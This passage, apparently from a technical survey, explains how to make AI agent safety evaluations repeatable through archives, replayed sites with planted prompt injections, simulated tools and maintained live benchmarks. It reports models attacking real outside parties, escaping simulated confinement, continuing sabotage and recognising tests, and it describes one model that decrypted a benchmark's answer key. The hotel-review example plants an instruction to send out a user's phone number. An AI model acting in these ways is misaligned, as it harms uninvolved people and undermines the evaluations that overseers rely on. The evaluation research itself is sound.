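*Only One Out of Five Archived Web Pages Existed as Presented* (2015), a study of many sites, found that at most 38.7% of archived pages had parts that were consistent in time, and at most 17.9% were also complete. However, *A Framework for Evaluation of Composite Memento Temporal Coherence* (2014) points out that a part saved much later than the page may still be correct, while one saved seconds later may be wrong. For example, a logo can stay the same for ten years, while a weather map can change within the hour.

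In a safety test, such a mixture could show a false claim beside a later correction, the same leak that a publication-date filter allows.

Archived pages can also change after testers select them. Aturban and colleagues opened 16,627 archived pages 39 times each over 442 days and computed a hash of everything that loaded. The hash changed at least once for 88.45% of the pages. Some changes were harmless, such as a new banner from the archive, but others came from the archive replacing parts of a page with different copies. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025) studied eight archives in *The Power to Never Be Wrong* and found that each let site owners evade accurate archiving, alter their saved pages afterwards, or both.

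An archive address is therefore not enough to identify the input to a test. Testers can avoid most of these problems by recording the page themselves in a real browser, which loads all the parts within seconds or minutes. A published hash of the WARC file then identifies the recording, though the page may still look different to two teams whose clocks or browsers differ.

### Planting the same attack for every model

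A recording lets testers add an indirect prompt injection to a real page without changing the live site. For example, testers can find the stored response that contains a page's hotel reviews and add an instruction to one review telling the agent to send the user's phone number to an outside address. Playwright's documentation demonstrates this kind of edit by adding a fruit to a recorded list. Testers keep the original recording as a control, because an agent that also fails without the instruction may be failing for another reason.

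Replaying recorded websites shows every model the same text in the same place. In the hypothetical 400-item test, recordings would keep all 80 offending pages from March available in September. Models must also be able to reach those pages, so the test must either include stored search results or start on the recorded page.

Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) built *IPI-proxy*, a tool that automates planting attacks on live pages. Its proxy requests the real page, inserts one of 820 attack texts from six published benchmarks and passes the result to the agent. The text can go into an HTML comment, an invisible block or an ordinary-looking paragraph, at any of six positions, which gives 14,760 combinations. The attack stays the same, but the rest of a live page can change. Using the same method on a recording would keep both fixed. By default, the tool uses a fixed template for the ordinary-looking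 paragraph. It can also have a language model write the paragraph, in which case testers should save the text and reuse it.

Agents given identical pages may not all receive the attack. An instruction in an HTML comment reaches an agent that reads raw HTML, but not one that works from screenshots. If testers count both as exposed, the second agent appears fully resistant. They should therefore check in the transcript that the instruction was part of the model's input, or place it in visible text. A page's scripts may also redraw the reviews and erase the added instruction, so testers need to inspect the rendered page as well as the edited file.

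IPI-proxy detects successful attacks with a separate server that logs any request the planted instruction causes. *Harness Matters* (2026) likewise measures security-relevant effects on the web page instead of in the agent's logs. This allows the same scoring for different scaffolds, including commercial agents whose internal steps are hidden. In a replay, the server that plays back the recording can detect successful attacks because it receives every request. If the agent tries to send the phone number to the outside address, the recording holds no response, but the request itself is evidence that the attack worked.

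### Forms and logins

Forms are harder to replay when the agent must continue after submitting them. Suppose the person who made the recording requested an insurance quote under the name "Anna Lee", and the agent enters "A. Lee". Playwright requires the submitted data to match the recorded data exactly, so the agent gets an error. If nobody submitted the form during recording, there is no response to replay.

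Loose matching would return the quote for Anna Lee, perhaps with the wrong age and price. The agent may notice and try again, or it may report a false price, but the real site would not have caused this problem. A general "thank you" page avoids the wrong details, but it also accepts a form with a missing date of birth, which the real site would have rejected. Passing the form to the real site gives a correct reply, but it sends invented or private data to a real company.

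The best choice depends on when the harm occurs. If the test measures whether an agent enters a password on a fake login page, testers can score the request and stop the run there, so the missing reply doesn't matter. If the harm comes later, such as a bank transfer after login, stopping at the login makes every model look safe on that item. Suppose 50 of the 400 items require a login and account for 10 of model A's 48 failures. If replay returns an error at each login and testers count those runs as safe, the failure rate falls from 12% to 9.5%. Leaving out the 50 items gives 38 of 350, or 10.9%, but the test then covers no logged-in behaviour.

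Testers can sometimes record the site after logging in and start the agent on a logged-in page. The replay server doesn't check passwords, so it can show the account page to any agent. The recording may contain login cookies and personal details, which testers must remove before they share it.

A replayed site can't store what the agent does. If an agent orders a lamp and then opens its list of orders, the replay server returns the recorded list, which has no lamp in it. A careful agent may conclude that the order failed and place it again, so a test that counts unwanted purchases would record a mistake that replay caused. For such tasks, testers need a site rebuilt as working software, with a database that stores the order.

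## Simulated websites and simulated tool responses

Testers can simulate a site that keeps track of an agent's actions either by rebuilding it as working software with its own data or by having a second language model invent a response to each click, search or command. Both methods avoid the real web, but tests repeat more reliably on a rebuilt site. Program code determines each response there, so the same clicks lead to the same pages, whereas a model may respond differently to the same request in every run.

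### Rebuilt websites

WebArena, an early example of simulated websites, has four web applications that testers run on their own servers. It includes 812 tasks and small programs that check the results. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 completed 14.4% of the tasks and people completed 78.2%.

Garg, Caples and colleagues, in *REAL*, object that some WebArena tasks are ambiguous, that agents can exploit shortcuts real sites don't offer, and that every team has to host the sites itself. They built and host copies of 11 popular sites, including "Omnizon" for Amazon and "Staynb" for Airbnb. Prices, stock and dates never change. A run works as follows:

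1. The scaffold opens a configuration address, which can also switch on a network delay or a particular error.
2. The agent starts on a site where it is already logged in and meets no puzzles designed to keep bots out.
3. The site saves every change in the browser's local storage, a small store of data that the browser keeps for each site.
4. When the agent finishes, software compares the storage before and after the run and checks the difference against a list of expected entries.
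5. Opening an address that ends in `/clear` empties the storage for the next run.

If the task is to book a room in London for 12 to 14 December and message the landlord, the expected entries could include the room, the dates and the message. For tasks that ask for information, a judge model grades the answer against a marking scheme.

Scores can vary between studies even when the sites are fixed. Garg and colleagues report that GPT-4o completed 14.3% of REAL's 112 tasks (16 tasks). Kara and colleagues, who used REAL for their network-fault experiments, measured 17.0% (19 tasks) without any fault. The two teams may have used different scaffolds or versions of GPT-4o, and chance in the model's outputs could also have contributed to the difference.

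Checking the final state also requires extra care in a safety test. An agent that booked the right room but included the user's passport number in the message to the landlord would pass unless the list of expected entries covered the content of the message. An agent that ordered the wrong lamp, noticed the mistake and cancelled the order might leave no trace in the final state. Testers who want to count such events need a log of every action as well as the final state.

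Harm can also begin on one site and end on another. Zoo, the environment in *From the Wild Web to the Zoo*, therefore connects simulated email, identity management, shops, collaboration tools and web analytics in a single network. Testers can inspect each service's stored data and restart everything from the same state. If an email contains a planted instruction to change the delivery address in a shop account, testers can check the shop's data to see whether the agent obeyed. They must reset all the services together, because if they restored the shop but not the mailbox, the next agent would find a confirmation for an order that no longer existed.

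Yuan and colleagues argue that rebuilt sites make agents look more robust than they are, because most of these sites lack pop-ups, cookie notices and slow connections. When Kara and colleagues added a fake bitcoin pop-up to REAL, GPT-4o clicked it in nearly every task, which supports this view. Rebuilding sites by hand is also expensive. WebForge, a capability benchmark, addresses both problems by having models build the sites. One model plans a task, a second builds its website, and a third repairs faults and adds pop-ups, cookie notices and delays. A fourth follows the planned solution in a real browser to confirm that the task can be solved within 50 actions. Of 1,260 generated tasks, 934 passed. Gemini 3 Pro, the best model tested, solved 75.9% of them, and GPT-5.2 solved 59.5%.

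Each WebForge site is a folder of files that opens in a browser without a server, so two teams can easily confirm that they have the same copy. Some sites compute a code from everything the agent has done, and the agent reports the code as its answer. However, one set of models wrote all the sites, so the sites may share patterns of wording and layout that real sites lack and that an agent may learn to recognise.

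### Completing a task within policy

ST-WebAgentBench turns WebArena into a safety benchmark by adding rules that the agent must follow. For example, a rule might require the agent to ask before it deletes anything. A task counts as completed within policy only if the agent finishes it without breaking a rule. Yuan and colleagues report that agents completed 24.3% of tasks, but only 15.0% within policy. Agents therefore broke at least one rule in about 38% of the tasks they completed (9.3 of every 24.3).

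The gap between the two rates is more informative than completion within policy alone, which rises with skill as well as restraint. Suppose a newer agent completes 80% of the tasks and breaks rules in 38% of those, the same share as before. It breaks rules while completing about 31% of all tasks, up from 9%. Yet its completion within policy is about 49%, more than three times the old figure, which makes it appear much safer. Neither rate counts rules broken in tasks the agent failed to finish, so a safety report should also give the share of all runs in which the agent broke a rule.

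### Tools played by another model

A rebuilt site can respond only to actions its builders programmed. A model that plays the tools can respond to anything:

1. Testers write a scenario that describes which systems exist, who owns them and what the tested model can discover.
2. The tested model writes a tool call, such as a request to fetch a page.
3. The scaffold sends the call to the simulator model, along with the scenario and the earlier calls and responses.
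4. The simulator writes what a real tool might have returned.
5. The scaffold passes this text to the tested model, which chooses its next action.

Nothing executes the tool calls, so testers can observe dangerous behaviour without exposing anyone to it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) reports tests in which another model simulated every tool call. Anthropic had deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. It ran this model, the same model before that training, and several of its public models through simulated security incidents. The model trained to cheat broke out of its simulated confinement and attacked simulated outside systems. None of the others misbehaved to the same degree.

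In September, Anthropic published results from a simplified scenario of this kind. A model trained to cheat attacked an outside service in 38% of runs (uncertainty range roughly 26% to 52%), while eight models without that training never attacked it.

Simulated responses vary between runs because the simulator's output is partly random and depends on the exact wording of each call, so two models that request the same page in different words may receive different pages. If the simulator is a hosted model, its provider may also update it between runs. Responses may also be inconsistent within a long run. For example, a file the simulator invented may have three lines at step 4 and five at step 20.

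A fixed random seed removes some of the first kind of variation, if the provider supports one, but only while the input stays identical. Once the tested model words a call differently, the simulator is responding to different text and the seed no longer helps. (Petri, a simulation tool that Anthropic released publicly, uses "seed" for something else, the written description of a scenario.)

Storing the state of the simulated world helps more. If the scaffold keeps a record of every file, account and message, and gives it to the simulator with each call, the file from step 4 should still have three lines at step 20. Testers can also have ordinary code handle files and databases, so the simulator writes only what code can't supply, such as a reply from a person. They can save responses and reuse them for identical calls, but new calls cause the same problem as requests missing from a cache.

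Another approach is to start every model from the same partly finished transcript. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, did this to test whether models would continue sabotage that was already under way. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, actively continued it 7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 4% and Claude Opus 4.6 3%, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. Because every model had the same opening, differences in what happened earlier could not affect the results. But the test measures how often models continue sabotage, which may differ from how often they would begin it.

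Some simulators are designed to vary their responses. In Anthropic's tests, the model that simulates the tools also tries to provoke misconduct, so it adapts to each model being tested. Anthropic says that this probably produces more harmful actions than a fixed environment would, and that the results depend on details of the simulator's design.

### Restarting a live run with one fact changed

Simulated tools also let testers return to a run from the live web, even if the pages have since changed. The testers cut the transcript at a chosen point, change one fact in it, and let the model continue many times while a simulator supplies the tool responses. They do the same with the unchanged transcript. In terms of Liu and colleagues' formula, this fixes the whole history up to one step. Any difference between the two sets of continuations that is too large to be due to chance comes from the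 changed fact.

Anthropic used this method in September 2026 to study security tests in which its models had reached real outside systems by mistake. In one test, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a system belonged to a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. Anthropic restarted the run with different facts added.

| Fact added to the transcript | Continuations in which the model engaged with the company's system |
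|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Record showing an established business | 67% |
| Notice on the system forbidding access | 23% |
| Message from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

Adding evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, but adding evidence that the model lacked permission made a large difference. The live transcript alone could not have shown which of the two explanations was right.

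Restarts can also show that a live result was a fluke. In another of the live runs, an unreleased research model stopped after recognising that it had broken into a real company's system. When Anthropic restarted the run from that point and allowed up to ten more actions, the model backed off in only 5.5% of continuations, so the single live run had made it look far more cautious than it was.

The method has limits, some of which Anthropic points out. An inserted fact may look out of place, and invented tool responses may differ from what the real tools would have returned. The model also reads its own earlier misconduct in the transcript, which can encourage it to continue. Anthropic measured this effect by reminding Claude Mythos 5 that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of continuations when the reminder came last in the transcript, but in only 40%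 when three of the model's own turns followed it. A different model restarted from the same transcript might never have begun the misconduct, so the restart can't show how often it would reach that point by itself.

### UK AISI's replay study

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) introduces the most detailed study of this kind so far. The study examines a live cybersecurity test from July 2026 in which Mythos 5 acted against people who had no part in the exercise, often describing them as simulated. The full report is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026).

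A long run produces more text than a model can read at once, so the scaffold replaces earlier steps with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues summarized the live run up to just before a key harmful action, then edited the summary to include up to 16 more pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real, uninvolved person and that the internet was real. From each edited summary, the model either continued the task for up to 50 turns with simulated tools or answered direct questions about the target.

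After about four edits, Mythos 5 described continuing as harmful and out of scope most of the times it was asked. But when it continued the task instead of being asked, it carried on with the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. The researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

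All the models in this experiment except Claude Opus 5.5, six of the seven, frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. When the researchers instead asked only whether the target was real, they found a clear gap between answers and actions in just three models. A safety test that only asked models what they would do, or whether an action was harmful, would therefore have missed much of this behaviour.

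Restarting from a summary also differs slightly from restarting from the full history. In a different live run, Anthropic paused Mythos 5 at many points and asked whether its actions could affect real systems. The share of answers acknowledging this possibility jumped from near zero to about 40% just after one summary replaced the earlier steps.

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 new scenarios to test whether the behavior was specific to one run. Each scenario gave the model a security exercise with a stated target and a summary of failed attempts to reach it. Claude Opus 5 simulated the environment for all eight models, including itself. The researchers recorded how often each model attempted the final step of an attack on an outside party, and how often it stated in its reasoning that its tool results were fabricated.

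| Model | Attempted the final step | Stated that tool results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Opus 4.8 often ran out of room for text before the end, so its rate might have been higher in longer runs. The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the restart experiment because it so often recognised the simulation.

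Recognising a simulation is different from suspecting a test of one's own conduct. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of such a test in only 2% of its runs, while newer Anthropic models did so much more often. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45% of its answers identified a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend.

### From the simulated rate to the live rate

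The case for using simulated results to judge how a model will behave on the live web can be set out in two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model acts on simulated inputs as it would on real ones.
2. The simulated inputs resemble those it will meet on the live web.
3. Therefore, its failure rate in the simulation predicts its live failure rate.

Taken literally, the first premise is true whenever the inputs are identical. A language model's output probabilities depend only on its input, so the same text produces the same probabilities whether a web server or a simulator wrote it. But simulated text is never quite identical to what the real web would have returned, and the model may react to differences the testers consider trivial.

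A model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would not do to real people, which makes the failure rate in simulation too high. The rate may instead be too low if the model suspects a test of its conduct and behaves better than usual. This second effect is the usual concern about evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition, stated or not, that someone is testing it.

Anthropic found signs of the first effect when it tested eight models on simulated security exercises that they could not solve within the rules. In every run with severely harmful actions, the model's reasoning treated the situation as fake in some way. In 76% of such runs by Mythos 5, the reasoning treated the whole environment as simulated, and in the other 24% it treated the systems as real but the people as bots or actors.

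This doesn't prove that the belief caused the harm, since a model may adopt the belief to justify what it was going to do anyway. Restarts provide better evidence, and their results differ between models. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real to a transcript from Mythos 5, the share of continuations in which the model said it was real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still acted outside the exercise about as often. Only an unambiguous statement that the system was real stopped it from using its original route. The research model was more sensitive to whether it believed the environment was real. It backed off in every continuation when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the environment was real, and in none when the statement said it was simulated. For a model like that, the first premise fails if the simulation is easy to recognise.

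Opus 5.5 provides some evidence for the second effect. It never attacked in UK AISI's restarts, and Järviniemi and colleagues think, based on its transcripts, that this may be partly because it was more aware of being tested.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) produced simulated transcripts that models could not reliably tell from records of real use. But the 89% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for GPT-5.5, suggests that each new model may need a better simulation. Working software can also reveal a test. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* describes an agent that the institute placed in an isolated environment in April 2026. Despite countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its operators was.

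A model can also recognise more about its surroundings than it writes down, so counting its statements may miss much of its awareness. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool response from one of the model's live runs, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems at only 1% of its actions.

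The second premise concerns which situations a simulation includes, as well as how realistic they look. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic had never tested its models on a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and couldn't be solved within its rules, so its pre-release tests didn't show how the models would behave in one. It has since added such exercises, but it doesn't know how often the same conditions arise in ordinary use. If a model fails 80% of the time in a situation that makes up one in a thousand real tasks, that situation adds only 0.08 percentage points to its live failure rate.

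The simulator also affects how difficult misconduct is. When Mythos 5 did not complete an attack in UK AISI's scenarios, the main reason it gave in its reasoning was a practical obstacle, such as trouble opening an account. Companies create these obstacles on the live web, but in a simulation the simulator generates them. A more lenient simulator would therefore probably have produced a rate above 60%, and a stricter one a lower rate. The simulator's leniency would have less effect on a model that stops because it considers the attack wrong.

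The live and simulated rates for Mythos 5 differ widely. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs of the live test. That is 21%, with a margin of about 11% to 35%. In simulation, it reached the final step of an attack in 60% of UK AISI's runs and took a severely harmful action in 82% of Anthropic's. The three tests counted different things, but the live count also includes conduct less serious than the attack at the centre of UK AISI's study, so the difference in comparable conduct may be even larger. Part of the difference is by design, since the simulations began after failed attempts or tried to provoke misconduct, so the 60% and 82% figures are not forecasts of how often Mythos 5 would do harm on the live web.

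### Comparing models in the same simulation

Defenders of simulation can reply that a test can be useful without predicting the live rate. If a simulator exaggerates misconduct equally for every model, the safer model still gets the lower score. UK AISI's and Anthropic's simulated security exercises have four models in common, which allows a rough check of this.

| Model | UK AISI: final step of an attack | Anthropic: any severely harmful action |
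|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

Both tests put Mythos 5 well ahead of the other three models and Opus 4.8 second. They disagree about the order of the last two, but by margins too small to matter. The size of the improvement is much less certain, because the rate fell from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1 by a factor of 200 in one test and 2.5 in the other. The broad ranking is therefore credible, but a claim that one model is ten times safer than another would need much more support. Anthropic has reservations about how precisely its simulations rank models.

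The reply also depends on both models recognising the simulation equally often. Suppose two models each fail 20% of the time on the live web and in simulated runs where they don't suspect a test, but 5% of the time in simulated runs where they do. If the older model suspects a test in 2% of simulated runs and the newer model in 60%, the older model fails 19.7% of simulated runs (0.98 × 20% + 0.02 × 5%) and the newer model 11% (0.40 × 20% + 0.60 × 5%). The newer model appears almost twice as safe, although both fail equally often on the live web.

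In UK AISI's tests, the newer Anthropic models attacked less than Mythos 5 but suspected a test more often, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently attribute the lower attack rates to better alignment. Anthropic's simulations offer some evidence of real improvement, since Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severe actions less often than Mythos 5 even in runs where they concluded that the environment was fake. That comparison accounts for awareness of a simulation but not for suspicion of a test.

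Comparisons are most reliable when little else differs. If one model continues the same transcript with and without a single added fact, its awareness of the simulation should be similar in both versions, unless the fact itself reveals the simulation. Comparing a model before and after specific training, as Anthropic did in August, comes close to this, although training can also change how readily the model recognises a test. Comparing models from different generations or developers is riskier, and testers should publish each model's rate of stated awareness next to its failure rate. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model says that it is in a simulation, because Mythos 5 said the same about real people. If a model suspects a test and shows no misconduct, the result deserves less trust, and testers need runs on the live web to find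 out whether it holds outside the simulation.

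## Repeating a test on the live web

No snapshot or simulation can show what users encounter this week, so a test of how often models currently fail has to run on the live web. The test items need upkeep, because those written in March may be impossible or pointless by September.

A maintained live test runs on the live web, and its maintainers check every item before each round, then keep, repair or retire it. Most published experience with such maintenance comes from capability benchmarks for web agents.

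### How fast items expire

Mind2Web is a 2023 collection of tasks that people carried out and recorded on real websites. Two teams later checked how many of its tasks still worked. In *WebCanvas*, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024) tried 780 tasks about a year after the release, excluding any that mentioned particular dates or times. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) sampled 650 tasks the following year. The teams then built live benchmarks, Mind2Web-Live and Online-Mind2Web respectively, and recorded what happened to them.

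| Tasks | When checked | What the team counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 from Mind2Web | after about one year | no longer possible | 12% |
| 650 from Mind2Web | 2025 | invalid, or recorded path outdated | 47% |
| 542 in Mind2Web-Live | over three months | no longer possible | 1.3% |
| 542 in Mind2Web-Live | over three months | recorded path changed | 2.0% |
| 300 in Online-Mind2Web | after about seven months | invalid, or site now demands a CAPTCHA | 12% |

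The 12% and 47% figures for Mind2Web differ partly because of the extra year and partly because the teams counted different things. If a shop moves its filter menu, the recorded path is outdated, but an agent can still find the product. A benchmark that compares an agent's clicks with a recording therefore expires much faster than one that checks the outcome.

Safety items can also expire without showing up in any of these counts, because an item still runs without an error after its offending page is taken down.

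### Scoring steps that survive a redesign

Pan and colleagues made their benchmark last longer by scoring only "key nodes", the steps that every successful route includes. One task is to find top-rated upcoming adventure films on the review site Rotten Tomatoes. An agent may start from the home page or a search engine, and it may sort the list before or after filtering by genre. On any route, it must reach the page of upcoming films, filter by genre and sort the list, so those three steps earn the points.

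Where possible, the software recognises a key node by the page's address, because addresses tend to last longer than buttons and menus. It checks for an exact match or a required part, or asks a language model whether the meaning matches. To help maintain the tasks, it replays the recorded steps and reports any that fail. Over three months, the team deleted seven tasks and recorded new paths for eleven, which took about half as much human work per task as the original annotation.

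Testers could define key nodes for harmful acts, such as submitting a card number to a site other than the shop the user named. However, annotators can't foresee every route. A missed route lets a harmful run pass a safety test, whereas in a capability benchmark it makes a correct run lose points.

*Mind2Web 2* uses broad search tasks that don't depend on one site or a recorded route, and its judge evaluates only the agent's final answer. This makes the benchmark less sensitive to site redesigns, but a safety test must also cover what the agent did before it answered.

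### Emergence WebVoyager's rules

Even when the tasks stay valid, evaluators may run them differently. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited all 643 tasks of WebVoyager, the live benchmark that Kara and colleagues used in their network-fault experiments. More than 75 tasks had fixed dates, such as a hotel stay in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Evaluators had moved these dates forward by different amounts, often without saying how. The choice of date affects difficulty, because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month.

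WebVoyager's creators had not maintained it, so developers decided for themselves which tasks to drop. The company Browser Use removed 55 as impossible, though Akkil and colleagues judged that many of these were merely difficult. Skyvern removed 8 and Convergence removed 3. Google and OpenAI also removed some but did not say how many. Browser Use reported a success rate of 89% on the remaining 588 tasks. Counting all 55 removed tasks as failures would lower that rate to about 81%. Skyvern also reworded tasks, changing one that asked for a cookie recipe with five stars to accept 4.5.

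The revised benchmark has 535 tasks and fixes several of the conditions that had varied:

- A script fills in dates relative to the day of the test, for example a stay that begins 20 days later.
- Each task names the website to use, and an answer from any other site counts as a failure.
- A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a site the task needs.
- Evaluators may repeat a run only after an outside fault, such as an outage, and never after the agent's own mistake.
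- Two people grade each run against written criteria. They agreed on 95.9% of verdicts.

The guidelines also recommend running the agent from a US internet address, since sites change their layout and content by country.

OpenAI's Operator agent completed 68.6% of the revised tasks, whereas OpenAI had reported 87% on WebVoyager. Akkil and colleagues present the difference as a sign that earlier results were inflated. However, they had also replaced easy tasks with harder ones, and the websites had changed between the two tests, either of which could have lowered the score. To isolate the effect of the grading rules, someone would have to grade the same runs under both sets.

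A safety test could adopt most of these rules, but repeating runs after an outage requires more care. Search results may differ on the second attempt, which could then lead to a harmless page when the first would have led to an offending one. Testers should keep both transcripts and report how many runs they repeated.

### Checking every item before a round

The most systematic upkeep is in Yang, Ki and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONATRAIL*, a capability benchmark with 2,524 requests that an agent can fulfil only by consulting a user's browsing history. "Find me a book in the genre I usually enjoy" is one example. The history comes from agents that browsed 317 live websites, usually making five to eight recorded visits for each kind of request. Before each round, the keepers proceed as follows:

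1. Software replays the recorded visits on the live site, without using a language model.
2. If at least three of them reach their recorded final pages, the request stays.
3. Otherwise, a strong model receives the request with the correct target spelled out and tries to complete it by any route.
4. If the model fails too, the keepers try to revive the request by changing only the target, for instance to another book in the same genre.
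5. If that is impossible, they exclude it.

Each revision is published as a dated version with a list of excluded requests, so two teams can confirm that they used the same set.

Replays settle the easy cases, and the model handles only the rest. The model's ability therefore affects which requests stay in the benchmark. If it fails a request that is difficult but possible, and the maintainers cannot repair the request, they drop it and the benchmark becomes easier. A stronger checking model next year would keep more of the difficult requests, so scores could fall even if the agents have not changed. Maintainers can reduce this problem by using the same checking model in every round or by having people review its failures.

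Yang and colleagues also ran eight combinations of model and memory method three times each on the live web. Success rates had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 percentage points. This low variation is reassuring for comparisons within a round, but it does not show how much scores would change over several months.

Xue and colleagues promised to replace any expired task in Online-Mind2Web with one of similar difficulty. According to the dataset page, *Online Mind2Web*, they updated 36 of the 300 tasks on 3 November 2025. They added the date to the identifier of each updated task, so anyone with the run records can see which version an agent attempted.

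Princeton University hosts an independent leaderboard, also called *Online Mind2Web*, that lists the model, scaffold, cost and number of runs for each entry but not the version of the tasks, so readers may not see which version was used. Replacing 36 of 300 tasks can change a score by up to 12 points, and only 10 points separate the first entry from the tenth. Each entry is also based on a single run. The leaderboard's team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring how reliable agents are.

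### Recurring audits of chatbots

Safety audits of chatbots with web search use repeated live testing. One of the best known is the *AI False Claims Monitor*, run by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In each round, NewsGuard tests ten chatbots on ten false claims in circulation. It presents each claim as a neutral question, as a leading question that assumes the claim is true, and as a request from someone who wants to spread it, which produces 300 answers. NewsGuard's staff record whether the chatbot repeats the claim, refutes it or declines to answer.

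| Result | August 2024 | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated the false claim | 18% | 35% |
| Declined to answer | 31% | 0% |
| Refuted the claim | 51% | 65% |

The number of chatbots, the number of claims and the three styles of prompt stayed the same. The models and the web changed, and so did the claims, because the audit tests those circulating at the time. NewsGuard attributes much of the increase to the spread of web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they used to decline. Among the prompts that chatbots answered, the rate of repeated claims rose from 26% (18 of every 69) to 35%, so the end of refusals explains only part of the near doubling. The nine-point rise could reflect worse sources, more persuasive claims or models that are easier to mislead, and the audit's results don't show which.

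The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) audit how assistants report the news. In the BBC's first round, published in February 2025, its journalists found significant problems in 51% of answers to 100 questions. In the second, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries rated about 3,000 answers in 14 languages. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of all answers, serious sourcing problems in 31%, and major inaccuracies in 20%.

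Both rounds covered ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, but the questions, languages and most of the graders changed. The drop from 51% to 45% is therefore weak evidence that the assistants improved. The broadcasters also lifted their usual blocks on the assistants for the test. That gave the assistants a fair chance to cite the broadcasters, but the audit measured answers based on sources the assistants may not be able to reach in ordinary use.

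### When the model finds the test

A test on the live web can also leak into its own input. In search-time contamination, the model finds the test, its answers or discussion of it while it is taking the test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this on six sets of medical questions, a capability setting. They distinguish three kinds of leak and detect each differently:

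- **Metadata:** a search returns an address associated with the benchmark or with exam questions. Software matches addresses against a list of patterns.
- **Question context:** a page contains the wording of the question but not the answer. Software measures the longest stretch of text that the page and the question share.
- **Answer:** a page contains both the question and its answer. A language model reads the page and decides.

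On one human-labeled set, the answer detector caught 83% of the real cases and produced no false positives. The table shows the number of questions for which the agent Tongyi DeepResearch came across the answer. The researchers could inspect every step this agent took.

| Benchmark | Questions | Answer found | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 507 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 42 | 7.7% |
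| Medbullets | 298 | 9 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 34 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical subset | 149 | 3 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 23 | 0.9% |

Older benchmarks tended to leak more because exam-preparation sites and forums have had longer to copy them. Once the agent had read an answer, it usually adopted it. On MedQA, its provisional answer was right in 8% of cases just before it read a leaked answer and in 90% one turn later.

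It is harder to say how much this inflates a score. Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4%, on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the gap between the agent's score on all 149 questions (24.8%) and its score on the 77 without any metadata leak (20.8%). But the two sets of questions differ, possibly in difficulty too, and the study found that metadata alone doesn't reliably help. Leaving out only the three questions whose answers the agent found gives a score of 34 of 146, or 23.3%, which is 1.5 points lower than the full score. The same calculation for MedMCQA lowers the score from about 87% to 85%. Even these figures are rough, because the agent might have answered some of the leaked questions correctly without help.

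A high leak rate does not always inflate scores much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it already answered 97% correctly without search, so its score rose only to 99% with search. The leak rate also depends on the search tool. Valyu, an agent that seems to search selected sources such as the medical index PubMed, had no leaks on MedQA but leaked on 78% of questions that came from PubMed articles.

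Developers have reported leaks in their own tests. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (March 2026), Anthropic describes eleven cases among BrowseComp's 1,266 questions. In nine, the model came across published answers, mostly in research papers. In the other two, after long, fruitless searches, it guessed that the question came from a benchmark, worked out which one, found the benchmark's code and decrypted the answer key. The leaks added less than one percentage point to the model's score, even if it would otherwise have missed all eleven questions. The two decryptions matter more because they suggest that more capable models may get past other protections as well.

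Contamination will often make a model look safer in a safety test. If an auditor publishes a list of false claims and the evidence against them, the next chatbot to search for one of those claims may find the auditor's article. A correct answer based on that article is useful to people who ask about the claim, but it doesn't show how the chatbot would handle a claim that nobody has refuted yet. A model that finds a description of the test may also recognise that someone is testing it and behave more carefully than usual.

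### Blocking, withholding and marking the test

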